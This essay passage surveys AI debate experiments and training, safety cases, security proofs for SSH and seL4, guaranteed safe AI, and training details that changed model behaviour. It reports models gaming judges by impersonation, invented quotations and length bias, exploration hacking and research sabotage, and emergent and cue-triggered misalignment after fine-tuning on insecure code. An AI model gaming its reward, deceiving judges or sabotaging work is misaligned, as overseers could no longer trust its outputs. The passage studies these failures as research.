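Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning any 10 of the 40 would remove the majority. If someone picks the 10 at random, each of the 40 has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct is much less stable. If one step, picked at random, is wrong, each step has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the wrong one but the argument is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. Conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence tend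 to be stable, but mathematical proofs usually are not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts.

If the debate has *d* rounds after the opening claims, a prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever Bob does. If a prover is right about only a fraction *p* of questions, some estimator can limit that prover's average reward to about *p*/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. Honesty therefore earns a higher reward, but the difference is small. If ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/4,096. The computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

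If Alice cannot find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. This makes the protocol less useful but does not help a dishonest prover. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error. The corrected version appeared in July 2026, 13 months after the original.

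### Debates in front of real judges

These theorems assume that the judge is right about the last claim. Experiments have mostly tested the simpler question of whether listening to a debate makes people or weaker models more accurate at all.

Early results depended on the set-up. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one- and two-turn debates about short stories did not help people answer reading questions. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues used the same set of questions and found that debates between people did help. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) attribute the difference to details of the procedure. Judges in the later study could ask questions and decide when the debate ended. They also could not read the story, while the earlier judges had seen it briefly.

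*Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024) kept the hidden story and had two copies of a language model argue for opposite answers. The researchers compared 23 versions of the debater, some of them made more persuasive, for instance by generating many arguments and keeping the best. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments, because the extra skill helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. The result also held for human judges, who spent over 1,000 hours on the debates.

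Debaters can help a judge who cannot read the story by finding the relevant passage. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind instead gave weak judges problems in mathematics, coding and logic with nothing hidden from them. Debate still did better than consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, but it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. It could also make judges less accurate if they were much weaker than the debaters.

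Consultancy may also be too easy to beat. In most of these studies, the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time, and according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one AI judge believed the adviser about 90 per cent of the time. Arnesen and colleagues trained a better-calibrated judge and still found that debate was the only method in which stronger debaters led to more accurate judgments. The comparison also matters outside the laboratory because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

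In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the requirement to defend a false answer. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, and in the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them.

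Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, although in the theory a debate gets its power from its later rounds. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge*, an online account of the study, objected that the format was a grader with some help and not a real debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. Their result is good evidence for adding a critic, but it does little to test the 2018 theorem.

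The most direct test of the assumption that the judge is unbiased came in October 2026. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known topics in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a more specific question, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

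In the basic experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The improvement from debate is real, but people who read two very capable models debate were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

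Models did not benefit in the same way. When the researchers gave them no initial false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that just missed statistical significance. A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. This is a serious problem for developers who want to use debate at scale, because human time is expensive and they will need models to judge most of the debates.

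### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments used models that had already been trained, whereas the 2018 proposal was about how to train them. In its early work on training, Anthropic (2023) had already departed from the theory by dropping the tree of claims and having the judge read the whole debate as one conversation. This made the process less fragile, but some questions then took an extremely large amount of resources to settle. Anthropic also trained the judge on questions with known answers.

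The clearest success came in August 2026 with *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only for measurement.

In the ordinary version, Alice wrote a solution, and her reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour. She soon learned to win votes without being right. After 30 per cent of the training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. In the debate version, Bob criticised each solution and earned the votes that Alice lost. One network played both roles. The same tricks did not become common, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7 per cent, compared with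 a peak of 72.6 in the ordinary version and 77.3 for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who trains a model on questions without known answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so would not know when to stop training.

But the method worked only after the researchers capped Bob's criticisms at 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a cap, he wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Bob's standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode them.

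When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob easily persuaded it by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness. This supports the theory's emphasis on further rounds, although her rebuttals relied partly on capital letters and accusations. The researchers also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it favoured, but he improved only slowly. He could learn to recognise wrong solutions well enough, but he struggled to persuade the judge. If this is common, the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie may often fail for weak judges.

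Other groups have had less success. In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, researchers at Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping those that won. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. They worry that on hard-to-verify questions, models' persuasiveness will grow faster than their accuracy.

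### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe in a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one that relies mainly on debate. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time. It then hands over a paper, and the company resets the data centre.

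A theorem about debate would apply to this system only if the company could show several things about the training:

- Models with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy.
- Training has come close to such an equilibrium, and has not merely stopped making progress somewhere else.
- The models have not avoided trying certain winning arguments in order to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking.
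- The people who judge the final claims make few systematic errors, and the model that imitates them in most debates copies them accurately.
- People can settle the questions by judging small claims one at a time, and the arguments are stable.

Even then, the company would know only that errors are rare in training. It would have to keep training the system by debate during use so that its behaviour did not drift. It would also have to show that a few errors could not cause a disaster. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per session before it is reset, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions in a session. If training keeps the error rate below 0.1 per cent, the company can expect at most about one bad action per session on average. This calculation allows for errors that are as harmful as possible, but it fails if the system can coordinate its errors across sessions or if a single action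 can do great damage.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make this argument convincingly with current techniques. They call the lack of a reliable way to rule out exploration hacking a major gap. The prover-estimator theorem doesn't fill the gap about equilibria either. Its proof constructs a good strategy for Bob using a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that the strategy exists but not how training would find it. In an early attempt to train language models on the protocol, presented in 2026, reinforcement learning did not follow the incentives that the theory describes.

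The institute, UK AISI, based one of its new alignment team's research agendas on the gaps in the sketch. The results that followed include the prover-estimator theorem, which Irving developed with colleagues at Google DeepMind while he worked at the institute. He also co-wrote *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which studies how much human oversight a debate requires. The institute had suggested that several judges might do better than one, and Carro and colleagues tested this with funding from elsewhere. This work improves the protocols and the understanding of judges, but it does not provide the missing evidence about exploration.

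Practice has improved the theory of debate more clearly than it improved AIXI or the theorems about power-seeking. Human debaters found a winning strategy that the 2018 theorem had assumed away, and theorists responded with a protocol designed to defeat it. The idea of rewarding a critic for finding mistakes has also been used to train a large model, but the guarantee does not extend to that training because no training run is known to meet the listed conditions.

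None of the theorems above includes a judge with the kind of weakness that Kenton and colleagues encountered. Their judge was biased toward longer arguments, so they needed a word limit, and their result depended on it. Some theorists have begun to study flawed judges. In 2026, Voudouris and colleagues showed that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and proposed juries of varied judges as a remedy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven copies of the same model were no more accurate than panels of three.

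## Cryptography and verified software: proofs about models, failures in machines

The theorems about debate hold only under conditions that nobody knows how to check in a real training run. Cryptographers and the builders of verified software have worked with theorems of this kind for decades. They prove that a system is safe in a mathematical model, release it, and then find out what attackers and testers can do to it. Their experience is probably the best evidence of how well such guarantees hold up in practice.

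### What a security proof proves

A "proof of security" in cryptography is usually a reduction, a method for turning any successful attack on a system into a way to solve a problem that people believe is hard. For a protocol based on RSA, a widely used form of encryption, the problem is to recover a number from its encrypted form using only public information. As long as nobody can do that quickly, nobody can quickly break the protocol in any way the proof covers. Proving outright that nobody can break the system would require proving that some mathematical problem is hard, and Damgård points out in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* that nobody knows how to do this for any concrete problem.

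The proof is less useful if the recipe is inefficient. Suppose the best known method for the hard problem takes 2<sup>80</sup> steps. If the recipe turns an attack of *T* steps into a solution of about *T* steps, any attack also needs about 2<sup>80</sup> steps, unless it contains a mathematical breakthrough. If the solution takes *T*² steps, the proof rules out only attacks of fewer than 2<sup>40</sup> steps, which is about a trillion and well within the reach of an ordinary computer. The theorem is correct in both cases, but in the second the designers need longer keys to get a useful guarantee from it.

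Every such proof also needs an attacker model, which states what the attacker can see and do. In a common one, the attacker submits two messages, receives the encryption of one and has to say which it was. Guessing works half the time, so cryptographers call the system secure if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better. The model may also let the attacker submit other encrypted messages and see the decrypted results. But if the model does not include radiation from the decryption equipment, the proof does not cover an attacker who can measure it.

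### SSH: twenty-four years of better models

Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote computers, and more than 15 million servers on the open internet accept it. SSH encrypts each message and attaches an authentication code computed from a secret key, the message and its sequence number. If someone alters, drops or reorders messages, the code should no longer match.

Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and provably repairing the SSH authenticated encryption scheme*, showed that SSH's way of combining encryption and authentication was insecure. They proposed several small changes and proved that the changed versions were secure in a demanding attacker model. The proof was about a mathematical scheme, but a draft internet standard by Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) made a claim about software, stating that the encryption part of any SSH application with the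 changes it described would "provably resist" a list of attacks.

*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) describes an attack that the theorem did not cover. An SSH packet begins with its own length, encrypted. The receiver has to decrypt the length to know where the packet ends, and only then can it check the authentication code. An attacker could therefore replay a piece of recorded traffic as the start of a new packet, and the receiver would treat the first 32 bits as a length. By sending more data a little at a time and noting when the receiver reported an error, the attacker could work out that length, and from it 32 bits of the original message.

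The attack rarely worked against OpenSSH, then by far the most common version of SSH. A single attempt revealed 32 bits with a probability of about 1 in 262,000, and a failed attempt usually broke the connection. But SSH was supposed to reveal nothing, and an attacker could keep trying if a program reconnected automatically and sent the same password each time.

The 2002 proof was correct. In its model, the receiver gets a complete encrypted message and returns either the decrypted text or a single error symbol. The model has no length field and the receiver never waits for more data, so it can't represent an attack based on watching how long the receiver waits. Albrecht and colleagues found that one of the versions with a security proof would have been vulnerable if added to OpenSSH in the obvious way. Three others resisted the attack, but for reasons the proof did not address. Some natural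 repairs would also have failed. For example, removing OpenSSH's check for implausible lengths would have let the attack succeed every time.

The following year, *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) presented a model that included the missing behaviour. In this model, the attacker can deliver an encrypted message in fragments, and the receiver stores them until the decrypted length field indicates that the packet is complete. Paterson and Watson proved that SSH is secure in this model when it uses counter mode, which encrypts a message by combining it with a stream of bits generated from a key and a counter. In a talk, they noted that a standard for counter mode in SSH already existed when the attack appeared. A British government body recommended switching to it, and programmers made it the preferred choice. The standard came from Bellare and colleagues, so their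 design protected people from an attack that their guarantee did not cover.

SSH's developers added more encryption modes in 2012 and 2013, and other researchers proved those secure too. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) then showed that an attacker in the middle of a connection could delete the first encrypted messages without either side noticing. The proofs had assumed that both sides start counting messages from zero when encryption begins. In real SSH they start earlier, during the unencrypted greeting. Suppose the server's first encrypted message should be number 3. An attacker slips one extra, harmless message into the greeting, so the client now expects number 4. If the attacker then drops number 3, the client accepts number 4 because its authentication code matches.

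The paper with the proofs for the newer modes did not make this assumption apparent. Bäumer and colleagues found it in pseudocode that one of the paper's researchers had published elsewhere. Their scan of the internet found that 71.6 per cent of SSH servers supported a vulnerable mode. In 2015 the theorist Cédric Fournet warned the designers of TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, that a draft allowed a similar problem, and they went back to resetting the count. The warning apparently did not reach those responsible for SSH.

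The 2023 attack did not break the counter mode that Paterson and Watson had analysed. In *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026) examined whether the unaffected modes are secure, using a model in which the attacker can set the message counters. Cryptographers were still discovering what a model of SSH has to include 24 years after the first proof. The paper proves that counter mode withstands an attacker who sees only encrypted traffic but fails against one who knows what some of the messages contain. Of the eight modes studied, only AES-GCM was secure against every attacker considered.

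### Critics and defenders of provable security

The best-known critics of such proofs are the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007, first posted in 2004), they argued that the methods of pure mathematics often have limited relevance to cryptography and lead to misleading papers. They have collected examples ever since.

Bluetooth pairing is one of the clearest examples. When two devices pair, they exchange points on a curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate, and then display a six-digit number so that the owner can check that nobody has interfered. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this was secure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann broke it on every implementation, with a 25 per cent chance of success at each attempt. Koblitz and Menezes explain in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*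 (2019) that Lindell treated the points as abstract objects without coordinates, so in his version the six digits depended on the whole point. In real devices they depended only on *x*, and the attackers changed *y*. Lindell's seemingly harmless abstraction had led to a proof about a different protocol from the one the devices used.

Koblitz and Menezes describe a similar cycle in the history of TLS. A 2001 proof left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to the required length, and a 2003 attack used error messages about padding. A 2011 proof assumed that all errors look the same from outside, and a 2013 attack told them apart by tiny differences in timing. Koblitz and Menezes would still keep security proofs. They grant that a proof forces people to be precise, rules out whole categories of attack so that testers can concentrate on the rest, and sometimes exposes a weakness when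 a designer can't make the proof work. Their main complaint is that non-specialists stop looking for weaknesses once they hear that a system has been "proved" secure.

Oded Goldreich, a theorist of cryptography, called their original claims "utterly wrong". In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, he argues that the behaviour that harms a system is almost always something its designer did not expect. Intuition about what attackers will probably do is therefore worth very little, and only a proof that covers every attacker of a certain type can replace it. Damgård gives the example of Daniel Bleichenbacher, who broke an older standard for RSA encryption without solving the RSA problem, by exploiting a flaw in how the standard used RSA. If the designers had insisted on a reduction, even a wasteful one, they could not have left such a flaw in the standard.

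Goldreich and Damgård are right about attacks that can be expressed in the model. But a designer who overlooks an attack may also overlook the system feature that makes it possible, and so leave that feature out of the model, as happened with the length field. Still, a list of failed proofs cannot show that proofs are useless, because it includes no comparison with systems that nobody tried to prove secure. The original SSH design had no proof, and attacks broke it in both 2002 and 2009. Most of the repaired versions withstood the second attack. This suggests that trying to prove a design secure improves it even when the resulting guarantee has gaps.

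### A verified kernel on an unverified processor

Most software contains mistakes unrelated to cryptography, and proofs about these can cover the code itself. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. Its developers in Australia completed the first proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. People wrote the proof by hand and a computer checked it. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for every line of verified code. By 2015 the proof files had grown to about 500,000 lines.

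The central theorem is functional correctness, which means the code does exactly what a formal specification describes. This rules out classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of allotted memory. Later proofs extended the result to the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer need to trust the compiler. They also showed that the kernel stops one program from reading another's stored data. The seL4 project lists what the proofs assume: the assembly code, the code that starts the machine, the hardware, and devices that access memory directly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that people have reviewed these low-level parts thoroughly by hand, but that faults may remain.

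In January 2018 researchers disclosed processor flaws called Spectre and Meltdown. Hill, Masters and colleagues (2019) explain the cause in *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities*. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. But the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory, and another program can detect them by timing its own reads. An attacker who triggers a suitable wrong prediction can use these traces to learn secrets that the processor is supposed to protect.

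The processors were doing what their specifications required. Hill and colleagues write that since IBM's System/360 in 1964, the industry has defined correct hardware by the results it computes, regardless of how long it takes. This definition let programmers write software once and run it on many machines. It also meant that a leak through timing did not count as an error.

Spectre didn't refute any theorem about seL4, because the proof about leaks had always excluded the fine timing of the hardware. But it showed that this gap, which many engineers had considered a modest concern, could expose data on billions of processors. The people who knew the model best had already seen the danger. As CSIRO's *Crisis* recounts, members of the same research community published "Your Processor Leaks Information – and There's Nothing You Can Do About It" in September 2017, which argued that nobody could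 write an operating system free of timing leaks until manufacturers specified how their processors behave over time.

Patches have helped only partly. Randal (2023), in *This Is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, found that the defences in common use, even in combination, protect against only a small subset of the known variants. Researchers working on seL4 want to remove the cause instead. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, describes a kernel that divides the shared caches between groups of programs. Whenever it switches groups, it resets the processor's other internal memory and waits for a fixed time. Heiser, Murray and Klein (2020), in *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention*, found that this approach was effective and added little overhead in a prototype, but that existing hardware does not fully support it.

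The proof that seL4 prevents such leaks will therefore depend on a new contract between hardware and software, in which manufacturers make guarantees about timing that none used to make. There is also a gap between the manual and the proofs, as Sison (2026) acknowledges that what programmers would expect from reading seL4's manual is "not quite yet what's been proved". seL4 is one of the most thoroughly verified programs in the world, and after 17 years of work, the hard problems are where it meets the hardware and the programmers who use it.

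### The compiler that testers could not break

A study of compilers gives much stronger evidence in favour of proofs. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and a mistake in it can silently change what a correct program does. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers ran each program through several compilers and compared how the compiled versions behaved. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, most of them in GCC and LLVM, two compilers that much of the world's software depends on.

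They also tested CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. They found errors only in parts the proof did not cover. Some were in the part that reads the program, which had no proof at the time. Another arose because the formal description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, an oversight much like the one that destroyed Ariane 5. They found no wrong translations in the verified passes, which do most of the translating and optimising, after about six years of processor time spent looking.

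This is the closest the field comes to a controlled comparison. Testing for the same kind of error with the same tool found bugs in every ordinary compiler tested, but none in CompCert's verified passes. In this case, the formal guarantee carried over to a real machine.

CompCert's proof faced an easier test than SSH's in one important respect. Csmith checked whether a program and its translation behave the same, which is exactly what the theorem is about. Nobody in the study measured the compiler's timing or checked how it responded to half a program. An attacker can exploit behavior that the proof doesn't cover, and has good reason to. If a capable AI system searched for ways around its constraints, a proof about those constraints would be in the same position as SSH's.

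### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out a general scheme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least that the probability of it not doing so is below some bound.

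Suppose a neural network controls the inflow to a 100-litre tank, and the specification is that the tank must never overflow. In the world model, the pipe delivers at most 5 litres a minute, a sensor reports the level once a minute, and the valve takes up to a minute to close. Engineers add a small program that closes the valve whenever the reading is 90 litres or more, whatever the network outputs. In the worst case, one reading is just under 90 litres, the next is just under 95, and the tank holds just under 100 when the valve shuts, so it cannot overflow.

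This argument works for any network, including one that chooses its actions to flood the building. The approach is attractive mainly because the engineers do not have to understand what the network has learned. But if the real pipe delivers 6 litres a minute, the level can reach almost 102 litres and overflow the tank, even though every step of the proof is still correct.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it can provide a guarantee only about an approximation of the world. He thinks no adequate approximation is available for the threats that people worry about most. To prove that an AI system will not help to create a dangerous pathogen, for example, someone would need a formal account of what makes a molecule harmful in a human body, as well as accurate measurements of the situation in which the system acts.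 He doubts that AI will supply such models soon enough to matter. He also points out that anyone can check a mathematical proof on paper, but to trust a guarantee about a physical machine, people must keep inspecting that machine.

Defenders of the approach accept, as Dalrymple and colleagues wrote, that every guarantee is relative to a model. They reply that engineers seldom need an exact model, only one that errs in a safe direction. If nobody knows the exact flow through the pipe, the engineers can assume 10 litres a minute and close the valve at 80. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simple backup system when they diverge. Many defenders would start with software and digital hardware, where models are already good, and leave biology for later.

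The reply works for the tank because everyone knows that a higher flow is more dangerous. It works less well when nobody knows which quantity matters. No safety margin on the strength of SSH's encryption would have stopped an attack on its length field. The relevant quantities are hard even to list for an AI system that acts through conversation, code and money. Dickson's objections therefore seem strong against a guarantee that an AI system will do no serious harm in the world at large, but weak against guarantees for narrow systems with few ways of affecting anything.

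The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the scheme, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme planned to combine world models and proofs into a "gatekeeper" that checks what other AI systems propose to do in settings such as managing an electricity grid. Such settings are a sensible place to start because engineers already have good models of power networks and can define what counts as a failure.

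The effort needed to write proofs has changed most since the scheme appeared. The developers of seL4 wrote their proof by hand, whereas AI agents can now write most of a long machine-checked proof. If this carries over to software, far more programs could have proofs like seL4's. But the attacks on SSH described above exploited differences between the model and the machine, not errors in a proof, and making proofs easier to write does not remove those differences.

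### Specifications and boundaries

The successes in these fields depended on things that alignment researchers mostly do not have, such as a stable specification. A compiler should preserve the meaning of a program, and people can write that requirement down and use it for decades. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a language model to do what its user intends. The answer depends on the user, the request and the circumstances, and developers keep revising their written guidelines. They also replace their models every few months, so a proof about one version might not apply to the next.

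The other is an abstraction boundary that engineers enforce. Programmers can ignore the wiring of a processor because manufacturers build and test every chip to behave as its manual describes. When Spectre revealed a gap in this abstraction, the seL4 researchers asked for a stricter contract. A neural network has no such internal boundaries. Its developers did not assemble it from parts with agreed behaviour, and it receives a user's instructions in the same stream of text as a stranger's web page. Theorists who describe a network as an agent with a goal have no such contract to ensure that it behaves like one.

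Cryptographers could also recover from being wrong, which alignment researchers may not always be able to do. Cryptographers had 24 years to attack SSH, correct the model and try again. After the 2023 attack, 28 of the 33 software vendors they notified released a patch within a few months.

Both conditions hold for much of the machinery around an AI model. Engineers can specify which files a program may read, which computers it may contact and how much money it may spend, and a kernel like seL4 can enforce part of that. People also know how to specify that programs must be kept apart, which OpenAI failed to do in the incident of July 2026, and to some extent how to prove it. But an AI system that does research for a company needs permission to change the company's code, and a proof that it stays within its permissions does not show that its changes are honest.

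## Small training and set-up details that changed how models behaved

The attackers who broke SSH exploited features of the software that the proofs had left out. AI developers have had similar surprises. In each of the four episodes below, researchers know which small detail had a large effect on what a model did, whether it was a few characters of code, the wording of a prompt or a network setting. The episodes are the strongest evidence from AI itself that safety depends on details. They don't show whether abstract theory could have helped, because a failure with a tiny cause can still follow a general rule.

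### Two wrong signs

The oldest episode dates from 2019, when language models were far weaker than today's. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue excerpts from books in a positive and happy way. People compared four continuations at a time and picked the best, and a second network learned to predict their choices from about 5,000 such comparisons. GPT-2 was then supposed to maximise this reward:

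*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the excerpt, *y* is the continuation and *r* is the rating that the second network predicts. The original GPT-2 would write *y* with probability ρ, and the model in training would write it with probability π. The second term penalizes text that the model is much more likely to write now than before training. Without the penalty, the model drifted into strings of cheerful words that made no sense.

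While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The likeliest reading is that one error reversed the whole of *R* and the other reversed the penalty a second time, so the penalty came out right and only the rating stayed reversed. Some invented numbers show the difference, with β at 0.1:

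| Continuation | Rating *r* | Log ratio | Correct reward | Whole reward reversed | Penalty reversed as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Offensive | −3 | 1 | −3.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 30 | −4.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty for straying from the original model's text. Flipping only the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but with both flipped, the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Because the instructions told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt it was continuing was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested a way for any labeler to stop training,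 like the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory stop the production line.

People can understand the bug's effect without knowing anything about GPT-2, because a good optimiser with a reversed objective will do the reverse of what its designers want. Carey had built his off-switch example around the same mistake two years earlier, and a stop cord works like the hard-coded switch he recommended. His model therefore pointed to the right safeguard, although nobody could have used it, or any other theory of ideal agents, to find the bug in the code.

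The same project produced a less dramatic example that involved no bug. The instructions for people comparing summaries required them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and a hurried person can check for it quickly. The resulting model copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time when it summarised Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time with news articles. The people comparing summaries preferred the model's to human-written ones in 96 per cent of cases for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles, but OpenAI's researchers thought the human-written ones were better. The general warning that a proxy can differ from the true objective covers this case, but only someone who had read the instructions could have guessed that the difference would be copying.

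### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate depended heavily on the questions. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as strongest in GPT-4o and one version of the open model Qwen.

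In a control experiment, the assistant's answers stayed the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that one can explain the assistant's behaviour here without assuming bad intentions.

To see how this could work, suppose a learner is inferring whether a careful or a malicious assistant wrote the examples, and starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 against malice. A careful assistant leaves an unmentioned security hole in 1 task out of 100, and a malicious one in 1 out of 2. Each insecure example therefore multiplies the odds of malice by 50, and after three examples they are 12.5 to 1 in favour. But if the user has asked for insecure code for a class, both kinds of assistant are equally likely to supply it, so the odds do not change.

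Nadaf contrasts this account with one in which bad behaviour spreads as a by-product of optimisation, because adjusting a network to write insecure code may also disturb whatever else depends on the same internal values. To test the two accounts, he had an unmodified 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen process the same text under two instructions, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how the network's internal activity differed. The difference was similar across four unrelated subject areas. When he removed the component of the activity that matched this difference throughout fine-tuning on bad data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. When he added the matching component to a model that had never been fine-tuned, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were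 misaligned.

This is good evidence that the bad data act on a representation of character that the model already has. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity as it reads a question, measured before any fine-tuning on bad data, can be used to predict how well aligned its answer will be after the fine-tuning. Nadaf found that the same amount of bad data did more harm when he spread it over four subjects. This also fits the account based on inference, because several kinds of bad work are better evidence of a bad character than one.

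But Nadaf's intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it isn't yet a practical remedy. The answers from his own fine-tuning runs did not reproduce the original study's best-known contrast. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. The expected difference appeared only in measurements of how the first step of training changed the model's preferences between answers. The strongest version of the inference account also implies that the network should be able to change character with almost no loss of performance on ordinary text. Nadaf found the opposite: there was about seven times as much resistance to such changes as to random ones.

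The teaching version was also less harmless than it had seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned models the usual questions, then asked them again with a cue from the training data. The cue might be a request to format the answer as Python code, a mention of a class or, for a model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes, a reference to the sea.

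| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good answers | at most 0.4% | 25.0% |
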